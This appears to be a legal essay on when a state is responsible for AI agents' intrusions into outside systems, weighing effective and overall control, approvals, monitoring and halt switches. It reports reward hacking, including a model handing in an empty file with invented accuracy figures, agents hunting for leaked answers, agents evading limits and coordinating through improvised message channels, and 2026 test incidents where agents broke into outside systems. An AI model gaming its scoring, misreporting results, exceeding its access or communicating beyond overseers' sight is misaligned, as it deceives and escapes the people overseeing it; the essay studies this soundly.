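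Not all training has that much effect. Earlier studies had found that models trained to exploit flaws in their scoring sometimes began to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training a model to see such cheating as acceptable. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented the cheating as compatible with good behaviour, and used coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests to teach it to cheat. The documents didn't prevent the other misconduct. The comparison with the manual therefore fits training on documents better than training on rewards.

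If rewarding small cheats can produce misconduct that nobody rewarded, a developer may shape a model far more directly than the CIA shaped the contras and still not know what the model will do. A reward is therefore poor evidence that anyone instructed the entry into the hospital. It is better evidence of control over the agent's general tendencies, but effective control concerns a particular operation.

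### Ignored and exceeded instructions

The ministry may reply that the agent departed from its instructions. Article 7 rules out that defence only for state organs and bodies with public powers. For anyone else, the International Law Commission's general rule is that the state does not bear the risk that they will carry out lawful instructions unlawfully.

In the United Nations text, the Commission qualifies this by asking whether the act was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". Entering a machine on the attackers' route looks incidental to tracing them, while encrypting the hospital's files for ransom would clearly go beyond the mission. The word "incidental" can mislead, because earlier in the same commentary the Commission excludes acts that were only "incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation and had escaped the state's control. The passages can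 be reconciled by reading the earlier one as covering acts on the fringe of an operation and the later one as covering the means of carrying it out, but each side in the hospital case could still quote the passage that supports its position.

A second qualification is that if outsiders act under a state's effective control, their acts are attributable to the state even when they ignore particular instructions. If officials were directing the tracing operation step by step, a line in the prompt such as "stay out of hospitals" would not protect the ministry. If they had only set the goal and left the agent to pursue it on its own, this qualification would not apply, and the claimant would have to argue that the entry was incidental to the mission.

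The Yugoslavia tribunal was stricter with states, writing in the Tadić judgment that those which entrust functions to others "must answer for their actions, even when they act contrary to their directives". Goal-setting also fits the tribunal's overall control test fairly well, because the test only requires a state to help plan a group's general activity. A ministry that pays for a fleet of agents and decides what earns them a reward has arguably done that, if the test applies to software at all. The International Court of Justice would probably disagree, since it held that even planning the contras' whole operation was not enough in itself.

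### Ten points for the service, one for each boundary

It is often hard to say whether an agent has disobeyed. A misspecified reward leads to the wrong behaviour even when a model does exactly what scores best. In *Maco-RL* (2026), an AI grader used in training was too lenient about invalid uses of tools, which contributed to repeated collapses in the model's reward. Training remained stable after the researchers strengthened the checks, shortened the runs, and stopped any run at the first malformed call and gave it zero reward. The original scoring had penalised these errors too lightly, so the model was not disobeying anyone when it made them.

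A reward can set a low penalty for intrusions in the same way. Suppose the ministry chooses the reward for an agent that restores failed services. The agent earns 10 points for restoring a service and loses 1 point for each boundary it crosses into someone else's system. It can ask the owners for access, which works 60% of the time, or go through their systems without asking, which always works.

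| What the agent does | Chance of restoring the service | Boundaries crossed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the owners | 60% | 0 | 6 |
| Goes through three systems | 100% | 3 | 7 |
| Goes through nine systems | 100% | 9 | 1 |

An agent that maximises this reward will go through three systems rather than ask. If it cannot ask, it will go through up to nine rather than give up.

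The ministry probably didn't instruct the agent to make the crossing. The agent would have earned the full 10 points by restoring the service without crossing anything, so the reward didn't require an intrusion, though it didn't forbid one either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents in mazes where reaching the goal earned 1 point and every other step lost 0.1. Nobody would read that deduction as an order not to move. The ministry's penalty likewise deducts points for an intrusion without forbidding it.

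The answer would change if the officials knew that the only way to restore the service was through the hospital's server. Telling the agent to restore it would then amount to telling it to enter the server. A court could also more easily find that crossings were incidental to the mission if the officials saw the agent cross boundaries regularly in tests and left the penalty at 1. The ministry couldn't plausibly say that it had never considered crossings, because it had set a penalty for them.

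The penalty would have to be more than 4 points, or more than 8 if monitors caught only half the crossings, for asking to be better than even a single crossing. The ministry could instead give no reward for any run with a detected crossing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for coding tasks, where a solution earned nothing if an AI judge classified it as a successful cheat. The ministry's agent would then do better by asking only if monitors caught more than 40% of runs with crossings. If asking was impossible, the agent would still gain by trying a crossing, because getting caught would score no worse than giving up. But the rule would at least be good evidence that the ministry meant to forbid crossings.

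### Exploiting a loophole

An agent may also score well without doing the task at all, which researchers call reward hacking. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward that a developer measures from the true reward, which is success at the underlying task. A reward-hacking agent exploits a loophole in the proxy. The agent in the example above did restore the service, whereas a reward-hacking agent might only make the status page show that the service was running.

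In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. One task was to train and evaluate a prediction model. A DeepSeek model read the program that would check its submission, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and handed in an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". In about 72% of such episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale, often treating the exploit as ordinary problem-solving.

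The models' exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer had trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Simple changes to the test environment removed nearly 88% of the exploits without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

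Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models hard coding problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover an answer. They searched the project's history, then the stored data behind it, and then the whole file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes the behaviour to training environments that did leak answers. Such leaks can be common. *Maco-RL* reports an early run in which models used exposed answers in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward.

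An agent that hacks its reward follows the scoring but not the task. Article 8 should give more weight to the task, because a ministry has hardly instructed an agent to deceive it with a false status page. The hospital intrusion is different because it served the ministry's purpose: the agent searched off-limits hospital files for the attackers' names, which the ministry wanted. If the ministry had clearly forbidden this, the agent disobeyed. Disobedience would be difficult to show if the prompt asked only for a result, as Thaman's prompts did.

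### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a well-known example in which researchers trained video game agents to collect a coin, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

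Brown and Young studied this in their mazes by training agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then offering them pairs of objects and recording which they reached first. The training had not determined how the agents should choose between unfamiliar objects, but their preferences were consistent enough for a simple ranking to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents trained on a second goal also kept some preference for features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. These agents were far simpler than a language model, but the results show that an agent can have a stable preference that nobody chose.

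Suppose the ministry rewarded its agent for removing intruders from the ministry's own practice networks. The agent might learn to pursue intruders wherever they went. When it entered the hospital's server, it would be neither carrying out an instruction nor, in any ordinary sense, defying one. The claimant would have to prove effective control, or show that the agent was part of the state.

The model might also have acquired the goal when the developer trained it, before the ministry had the model. Gaeta reports Bo's argument that programmers keep significant control over an autonomous weapon even while someone else is using it, because they partly decide how it will behave once activated. Bo is concerned with programmers' personal guilt for war crimes, and would limit that guilt to those who could foresee the risk. Even if Bo is right, a private developer's control over a model would not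 make the model's acts attributable to a state unless the state had instructed, directed or controlled the developer.

### Whom do people hold responsible?

In experiments, people without legal training also distinguish between ordering an act and setting an aim. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. Just over 50 people read each version of the story.

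| What the user asked for | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Money, with the method left to the AI | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the method | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's rating as a cause fell by about 31 points when he no longer specified the method, but hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. But the version in which he specified the method also made him a criminal, so participants may have been reacting to his intentions as much as to his instructions. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI made the request and a human did the hacking, participants rated the human as the greater cause whether or not the AI had specified hacking.

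Another version added a developer that had failed to run security evaluations, and a user who asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the losses. The user's rating was significantly lower than in the version without a developer, while the AI's rating was about the same.

Carro and Lagnado present these judgments as a description of how people think, not as law. Attribution under Article 8 doesn't depend on causation, and a state's instruction is still an instruction even if a developer was careless. The experiments are more relevant to national liability cases, where decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Even there, small changes in the story can change people's judgments a lot. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried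 it out, the user's rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although he had made the same request.

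## Does approving deployment amount to control?

An official's only role may be to sign the form that lets an agent run, without writing its task, reading its log or being able to switch it off. The legal effect of his signature depends on whose agent it is. If he works for the ministry that runs the agent, he has put the state's own agent to use, but if he works for a regulator that licenses a company's agent, he has only allowed someone else to act.

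### The villagers and the base

The best argument that an operator's approval is enough comes from Pacholska's scenario of an automated defence system. A state called Alpha is fighting an armed group on foreign territory, and the system guards its base near the front line. The system looks for people who carry weapons, come within a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings. One evening the group attacks a village a few kilometres away, and villagers flee through the fields after dark, carrying machetes for protection. The base switches on lights and sounds warnings, but the villagers keep approaching.

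In one version, the commander asks his sentries to check. They confirm that the group looks hostile, and he authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human confirmation or authorisation.

Pacholska thinks Alpha may have broken no rule in the first version if the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. She cites a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which accepted that Eritrean shelling might have damaged civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

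The second version is a breach because nobody did everything practicable to verify the target. Pacholska attributes the breach to Alpha without asking whether anyone controlled the shot. The law of war places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and a commander cannot meet those duties if he cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets. His decision to use the system was therefore wrongful in itself. He is an organ of the state, so the decision was Alpha's act, and a claimant does not have to prove that the decision caused the deaths.

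This makes Article 8 unnecessary when a state fields its own system. But the argument treats the decision to field the system as the wrongful act, so it works only if that decision was wrong when the commander made it. Pacholska recognises a harder case, in which a complex weapon malfunctions even though it passed its legal review and the commander used it in conditions like those of its tests. She thinks it would be unfair to try the commander in a military court, which is one reason she proposes treating such weapons as state agents. If the commander was right to field the system, the act that the argument attributes to Alpha was lawful, and the claimant needs another way to attribute the villagers' deaths to the state.

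Gaeta holds that the attack itself is the state's act, whether or not there was a malfunction. She also points to Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces.

Governments disagree about whether such a malfunction breaks the law. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) report in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States does not consider unintended harm to civilians from an equipment malfunction a violation in itself. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm from their autonomous weapons even when a malfunction causes it. The American position is about breach, so it is compatible with treating the strike as the state's act.

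### Limits fixed in advance

Approval usually comes with conditions, and these may preserve a good deal of control. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful control over weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, by deciding beforehand where, when and against what they operate. Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without watching the heating switch on and off. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop.

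One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell a tank from a car, but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. The table applies Wood's types of limit to the ministry's agent.

| Type of limit | Wood's example | A similar limit on the ministry's agent | If the agent does something unexpected |
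|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A range of five miles | No connection to outside networks | Holds unless the agent finds a way round the barrier |
| Time and place | Switches itself off an hour after launch | Access that expires after an hour | Holds, but an hour is long enough to enter a hospital's server |
| Choice of target | Attacks only objects that are heavy, loud and shaped like a tank | May enter only machines that the attackers own | Fails if the agent mistakes the hospital's server for the attackers' |

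Wood defends meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on regulating weapons, not the test in Article 8. The two overlap when the limits are very tight. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, he has chosen the operation, and a court could treat his approval as an instruction. But an official who approves an agent on a condition such as "stay off military networks" has only excluded some targets and has not told the agent to enter any network.

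### An agent that does something new

Suppose the ministry's agent behaved perfectly during months of trials on practice networks and never tried to leave them, but then entered the hospital's server in its first week of deployment.

Under Pacholska's argument, the launch is an act of the state, but the hospital's government is complaining about the entry. To show that the launch itself was wrongful, the government would need a peacetime duty comparable to the wartime duty to verify targets, and proof that the trials were inadequate. Gaeta's approach is more useful to the government because it treats the entry itself as the state's act.

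Wood also argues that a user can control a weapon without being able to predict all its effects. A soldier who throws a grenade cannot predict where each fragment will land, but still controls the grenade. If he uses it where the fragments are likely to hit civilians, he has used his control badly. Wood would likewise say that an unpredictable autonomous weapon may be unlawful because its user cannot limit its effects, but that the user still controls it.

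The comparison is limited because a soldier knows roughly how far the fragments will fly, even though he can't trace each one, while the ministry had no such estimate for an agent that did something outside all its trials. Wood himself says that a system is under control only if its user can reasonably foresee the outcomes and knows how to narrow them, and the ministry may have failed that requirement without knowing it. He also rules out weapons that learn in the field. A present-day agent generally doesn't retrain itself while it works, but it does change its plans according to what it finds, so it is not obvious whether he would rule it out too.

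His argument is therefore strongest for limits that don't depend on predicting the agent. If the ministry had cut every route out of its network, it wouldn't have needed to predict whether the agent would try to enter a hospital.

### When the approver is a regulator

A regulator's permission has much less effect, because the licensee decides whether to act. A state licenses drivers, airlines and surgeons without making their work its own. If permission amounted to control, regulating a dangerous activity would make the state responsible for it, and the state could reduce its responsibility by not regulating.

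A licence to run defensive agents doesn't amount to effective control, because it doesn't direct the company to a hospital. Overall control requires support and planning, and licensing normally involves neither.

Article 5 also involves authorisation by the state, but it applies when the state hands over some of its own powers, as it does to a railway company's police. A licence to guard a private network transfers no such powers. If the law empowered the company to search other people's computers for evidence of crime, Article 5 would probably apply to those searches, and the claimant would not have to prove control.

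A regulator can still put the state in breach of its own duties. Bo and colleagues say that a state that fails to review a weapon developed by a private company is responsible for that failure, but not for the developers' conduct. The state may separately have breached its duty of due diligence. If a developer is working on the state's own weapons project, however, they say the developer's conduct may be attributable to the state.

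Some governments may want to examine a company's model before its release. If officials can test the model for a month but have no power to refuse it, their silence afterwards isn't even permission. If they could have refused, their silence is permission, but the company still chooses what to do with the model. However, if officials run the model in their own laboratory during that month and it breaks into someone else's system, they are the operator, and the case for attribution is the same as for the ministry.

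### Ultimate authority in Kosovo

One court has come close to treating a body that approved an operation from a distance as if it had carried out the operation itself. In *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered two complaints from Kosovo. After NATO's bombing campaign in 1999, the UN Security Council authorised a NATO-led security force, KFOR, and set up a UN civil administration, UNMIK. An unexploded cluster bomb killed one of Agim Behrami's sons and injured another, and he blamed French troops in KFOR for failing to mark or clear it. Ruzhdi Saramati complained that KFOR had detained him.

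The European Court of Human Rights held that UNMIK was responsible for mine clearance and that its failure to carry it out was attributable to the UN, because UNMIK was a UN organ. Saramati's detention was harder to attribute, because NATO commanded KFOR's operations and the Security Council had not ordered it. The Court still attributed the detention to the UN, because the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. It relied on the fact that the Council had delegated its powers expressly, defined the force's task and required reports. It accepted that a single permanent member could veto an end to the mission, but did not think this decisive. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court declared the complaints against France and Norway inadmissible. It struck out Saramati's claim against Germany.

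A regulator that licenses an agent, sets conditions and receives quarterly reports has similar authority. If that authority amounted to control, the state would be responsible for the intrusion even if its officials had never heard of the hospital.

The reasoning drew criticism almost at once. Giorgio Gaja, who was preparing rules on international organisations for the International Law Commission, noted in a 2009 United Nations report that the European Court had quoted the Commission's draft test of effective control without criticising it, then applied a different one. He agreed with commentators that under effective control the conduct would have been attributed to the sending state or NATO instead of the United Nations. This seems right, because the Security Council had created the conditions for the detention but had no part in deciding to detain Saramati.

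The European Court repeated its view in later Kosovo cases against Greece and Germany. But in the 2011 Al-Jedda case, in which British troops had interned a man in Iraq, it found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the troops, and attributed the internment to the United Kingdom. The Dutch courts also used effective control in the Srebrenica cases. The Kosovo decision is therefore weak support for attribution to a regulator. It is weaker still because, like the Dutch cases, it was about soldiers lent to an international mission, not a private company's agent.

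### What an approver knows

If the wrong lies in the decision to deploy, a court will want to know what the approver had learned by then. The oldest formal source of that knowledge is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, so the answer can be conditional. Gaeta cites Boothby's point that a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian objects from military ones could still be lawful if its users limited it to places and times with no civilian objects.

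The duty has several gaps. According to Bo and colleagues, there are few if any agreed standards for how to review a weapon, and only parties to the Protocol must do so. A system that learns may need repeated or even continuous reviews. Changes that affect how the law applies would probably require a new review, but it is unclear how to identify them. A state need not publish its findings, even when it concludes that a weapon is illegal. The ministry's agent may never be reviewed, because a program that defends a civilian network in peacetime is not obviously a weapon.

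Pre-release evaluations show how an agent behaves in tests, but they can miss rare behavior. An agent that enters other people's systems in 1% of its runs would still pass 300 independent tests about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. After 300 clean runs, the ministry could therefore rule out a rate of 1% with about 95% confidence. It could not rule out a rate of 0.5% with the same confidence, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 tests more than one time in five. If the ministry ran that agent 200 times a month, it could expect about one intrusion a month. The ministry would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

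Even that assumes real work resembles the tests. Bo and colleagues cite experts who doubt that simulations can properly test complex environments, and they distinguish reliability from predictability, because a system that rarely fails can still fail in surprising ways. A model may also detect that it is being tested, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may help a court because it records what the approver relied on. If the ministry's safety case assumed that the agent could not reach outside networks, and an official later connected it to one, the approval no longer covered what the agent was doing. But the argument is only as reliable as its assumptions, and the people who write it often work for the organisation that wants to deploy the system.

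Approvers may also defer too readily to the recommendations or test results they are given. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those to which people offload it. His main example of the second kind is software that recommends a decision before the person has formed a view. He thinks someone who habitually accepts its advice may have less control than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon after planning its limits carefully. An official who approves every agent that scores well on an automated evaluation is in much the same position as the person who habitually accepts the software's advice. The approval is still an official act, but it is poor evidence that anyone considered what the agent might do.

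### Approval under the two tests

When the ministry deploys its own agent, the intrusion is probably attributable to the ministry without either control test. The tests matter when the ministry approves an agent that a private contractor runs.

Approval alone could meet the effective control test only if it determined the particular operation. Permission to enter a named server tonight, for a purpose the ministry has chosen, might do so, although it would more naturally count as an instruction. General permission to defend the network would not be enough, since even the much greater support the United States gave the contras did not meet the test.

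Overall control is a little easier to establish, but approval alone is still not enough. A ministry could approve an agent in stages, first for a closed trial, then for use on its own network, and finally for connection to the internet. If the ministry also paid for the agent and used each stage to decide which missions the contractor should take on, it would be helping to plan the agent's general activity. A court willing to apply the test to software might then find overall control, but it would be relying on the ministry's part in the planning, which a single signature at the start would not provide.

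### Permission after a known failure

Suppose the agent enters a university's server in March, the ministry investigates and lets the agent continue unchanged, and in June the agent enters the hospital's server. By the second intrusion, the ministry has already seen the agent behave this way.

If the ministry runs the agent itself, this mainly affects breach. Pacholska's argument becomes much stronger, because a decision that was reasonable before March may be wrongful after it. On a related point, Gaeta suggests that a person who attacks with an autonomous weapon that has already struck unintended targets might have the intent required for a war crime.

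If a contractor runs the agent, knowing about the first failure doesn't give the ministry effective control of the second intrusion. The CIA knew of allegations that the contras were mistreating civilians, yet the contras' acts were not attributed to the United States. But renewing permission can change what the task includes. In January, "find out where the attacks come from" might not have included entering other people's machines. By April the ministry knew the agent traced attacks this way, and it asked for more of the same. A claimant could reasonably argue that entering the hospital's system was now incidental to the mission. If the ministry had renewed the contract on condition that the agent ask before entering any outside system, the same history would support its defence.

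A regulator's continued permission after March is chiefly evidence that it failed to exercise due diligence. Bo and colleagues list factors that matter under the Geneva Conventions, including the gravity of the breach, the means reasonably available to the state and its influence over those responsible. By analogy, a regulator that could have suspended the licence with a letter would find it hard to explain why it did nothing. The intrusion would still be the company's act, and leaving the licence in force would not be enough for the state to adopt it afterwards. That would change if the regulator rewrote the licence to require the company to pursue attackers into other people's systems, because the next intrusion would then follow from the state's instruction.

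## How do the tests come out when oversight is combined?

Operators seldom have only one kind of oversight. A ministry that approves an agent usually gives it a task too, and may also receive its logs and hold a switch that stops it. Suppose again that a private contractor runs the agent on its own servers, the ministry pays, and nobody at the ministry mentioned the hospital. (If officials ran the agent themselves, its acts would probably be attributable to the state without any control test.) The table treats the agent as the armed group and shows whether the agent's entry into the hospital's server would be attributable to the state. Each row adds to the one above it. "Contested" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

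| What the ministry does | Effective control | Overall control | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the agent | No. It let the agent run but chose no operation. | No. It supports the agent but has no part in planning. | No. The contractor decides what the agent does. |
| Also sets its goals | No, if the task was general. A task that covered the hospital would be an instruction, which is enough by itself. | Contested. Choosing missions looks like general planning, but an agent may not count as an organised group. | No. The contractor supplies the machines and settles everything except the aims. |
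| Also monitors it | No. The agent would have done the same thing unwatched. | Contested, as above. Logs add something only if officials use them to plan the next missions. | No. Officials know what the agent does but don't decide it. |
| Also holds a halt switch | Contested. Officials could start and stop the operation, but they didn't choose the hospital. | Contested. The claim is stronger if officials use the switch to decide which operations go ahead. | Contested. The agent acts only while officials allow it, but they must actually have used that power in all fields. |
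| Also signs off on each consequential act | Yes, if an official approved the entry. If the agent never asked, the answer is the same as for the halt switch. | Contested, but only because the test may not apply to software. Officials decide the agent's activity act by act. | Contested. The agent has little freedom left, but it runs on the contractor's machines and proposes every act itself. |

The answers on complete dependence assume that the contractor supplies the servers. If the ministry supplied them and also set the goals, the test in *Treaty-Following AI* would probably be met. A court that wanted proof of control in all fields would still hesitate until officials were deciding most of what the agent did.

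### What the combinations add

Monitoring and a halt switch count for more together than separately. If an official with both sees the agent enter the server and has time to cut the connection but does not, a claimant can argue that the official decided to let the intrusion continue.

A switch also counts for more when the ministry sets the agent's tasks, because the ministry can then arguably both start and stop an operation's activities, the two abilities the Tallinn Manual lists. But the agent still picked the route through the hospital, so a claimant would probably succeed only for what the agent did after the official saw it there.

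Sign-off gives the clearest answer, but only for acts that reach an official. If the agent decides which acts are consequential, some that the official should review may never reach him. An operator can also hand the review to software. OpenAI offers a mode for its coding agents in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions and, if the action looks risky, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. Actions that the second model considers safe presumably go ahead without a human decision. Legally, they are more like conduct within limits fixed in advance than conduct that an official approved.

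OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff it has paged don't respond within a short time. The agent would then continue after an alert only if somebody decided that it should, whereas an ordinary halt switch lets it continue when nobody responds. A decision to let the agent continue would be much better evidence of control than an unused switch.

### How an operator ordinarily stands to its agent

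The International Court of Justice found that money, training, equipment and general planning were not enough to make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. The Yugoslavia tribunal treats this kind of support as enough once it includes a role in planning. Any operator also seems to provide these things to its agent. If so, the choice of test would decide nearly every case in which the agent counts as separate from the state.

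It is accurate about money and equipment, because operators pay for an agent's computing power and give it tools and access to other systems.

The developer usually does the training, so a ministry that rents a model has done none of it, while a company that tests its own models has done all of it. Training also shapes a model much more than it shapes a guerrilla, and a developer can return a model to an earlier state, which a sponsor can't do with a militia. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a model it was training and went back to a version from three days earlier.

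The comparison is weakest on planning, because operators usually plan less than the CIA did for the contras. Someone who wanted to plan every operation would have little reason to use an agent. Still, an operator normally chooses the task that starts each run. A court applying overall control should probably count that choice as planning, since the tribunal allowed a group to choose its own means and tactics as long as the group shared a strategy with the state.

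So if an operator pays for an agent and sets its tasks, the tribunal would probably find overall control, but the International Court of Justice would probably not find effective control. This comparison leaves out how the work can be divided among several organisations. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act splits duties among the model's provider, the provider of the system built on it and the organisation that deploys it, and they argue that agents widen the gaps in what each of them knows. A state that pays for an agent and assigns its tasks may know very little about how the developer trained it.

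### Many agents under a coordinator

In some systems, a coordinating agent divides the operator's task and assigns the parts to other agents. This hierarchy is much like that of the groups for which the tribunal reserved the overall control test.

A software chain of command may be unreliable. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that served as "CEO". Results improved substantially at Anthropic's offices, but the same set-up then made a four-figure loss at the Wall Street Journal, where it ordered live fish and gave away a games console. However, militias also disobey their commanders, and the tribunal did not require perfect discipline.

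A better objection is that engineers can often give the same job either to one agent working for thirty hours or to a coordinator with thirty helpers. It would be strange if the ministry were responsible for the hospital intrusion only because its contractor had used helpers. A court could avoid this result by treating the whole system as one agent, but then there would be no group for the test to apply to.

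Agents can also organise themselves. EJIL: Talk! mentions a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In OpenAI's security tests that summer, agents working on separate tasks left messages for one another on an internal service meant for downloading software. They developed rules for sorting messages, addressing them to particular agents, sharing files and settling conflicts between their actions.

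These agents shared a system of rules, but they seem to have had no commander whom an operator could have instructed. They therefore fit the tribunal's test poorly, since it relies on influence through leaders. OpenAI also trains its models to work with helper agents through an official tool. A group formed that way, under a coordinator that the operator instructs, fits the test much better.

### Is a lone agent like a private individual?

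For a single person, the tribunal required specific instructions or later public approval. Like a single person, a lone agent has no chain of command, so a court that followed the tribunal's categories literally would apply the same rule to it. The reasons behind the rule are harder to apply to an agent.

One reason was that general authority over a man explains little about why he did a particular thing, because he has his own motives. This is less true of an autonomous agent. Anthropic found that in four incidents where Claude models broke into outside systems, the models were always trying to solve the exercises they had been given. The exercises explained why the models acted, but not why they chose those targets.

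Cassese's other reason was that a demanding test protects governments from people who falsely claim to have worked for them. An agent could make such a claim too, but logs and payment records will often show who gave it its task. The tribunal's argument for requiring specific instructions is therefore weaker for a lone agent than for a lone person. That doesn't make overall control the right test. The International Court of Justice objected to it because a state answers only for its own conduct, and that objection applies regardless of the number of agents.

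### Three security tests in 2026

Three organisations reported in 2026 that agents had attacked outside systems during security tests. All three had switched off the usual safeguards against dangerous cyber activity in order to measure what the models could do. The table draws on the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave and on UK AISI's *Incident Report*. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

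| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Claude models in outside systems | The UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Show that it could exploit a software flaw, in an isolated environment | Retrieve hidden data from a machine in a fictional scenario | Retrieve hidden data from a simulated network |
| Who watched | General security monitoring | For most tests, software that reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring, with nothing designed to watch the test live |
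| Who could stop it | On-call staff, who let a run continue in June and stopped the tests in July | Presumably Anthropic, which learned of the intrusions only from a later search | The institute's staff, who ended every run within an hour of the alert |
| Who approved it | OpenAI, as routine testing | Anthropic, as regular testing before release, in an environment that a partner had built | The institute, which deliberately allowed internet access |

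In each case the organisation ran the agents itself. A state in the same position would probably be responsible under Article 4, because its own officials used the agents. The control tests would matter if a court refused to treat an agent as a tool or as part of the state and asked instead whether the state controlled it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a test called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. By 5 July the agents' activity had disabled an internal service. Responders found that the agents had taken over the service, and they took it offline and restricted access. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems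 while looking for the answers to their tasks. OpenAI stopped the tests after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it connected its agents with the break-in.

Under effective control, the break-in would not be attributable to a state in OpenAI's position. Nobody chose Hugging Face or guided the agents towards it. The advice of 27 June comes closest, because staff considered whether to stop a run and let it continue. But the activity they had seen was inside OpenAI's own network, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so they were not deciding whether to allow that attack. Their advice would much better support a claim that the state had failed to take reasonable steps. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the June advice.

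A claimant might also argue that OpenAI in effect instructed the agents to cheat by setting tasks they could not solve. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. If officials know that a task has only one solution, assigning the task can amount to ordering that solution. But here the agents could have failed, which is a normal outcome in a test, and nothing in the task pointed to Hugging Face.

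Overall control is a closer question. OpenAI trained, funded and equipped the agents, and set every task. That meets all of the tribunal's requirements for a state except one, because OpenAI planned the separate tests but not the joint activity that grew out of them. However, OpenAI found that some of its models had learned to use improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the habit. A state that deliberately taught agents to organise in this way would have helped to create the group, but it's much harder to say that a state organised a group if the teaching was accidental.

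The case for complete dependence is stronger here than in the hospital example, because OpenAI made the main model, ran it and shut it down on 25 July. But it is again debatable whether OpenAI had used that power. During the worst of the activity, the agents were evading the limits it had set, and the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. The contested answers in the halt-switch row apply here too, though a court might reasonably think that agents that ran entirely on one operator's machines had no real independence.

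Closer review would probably have changed what happened. OpenAI later found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. If a human had approved one of those flagged actions, the state would have had effective control of it.

### Claude in other people's systems

Anthropic's four incidents involved four models and seven runs. In each, a single instance of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human turn. The models had used the test environment of a partner, which Anthropic named as Irregular, a security company. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 runs. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January and which Anthropic found in August.

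Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review those 9.2 million at one minute each. An operator on this scale can't monitor its agents the way the analyst at the ministry does.

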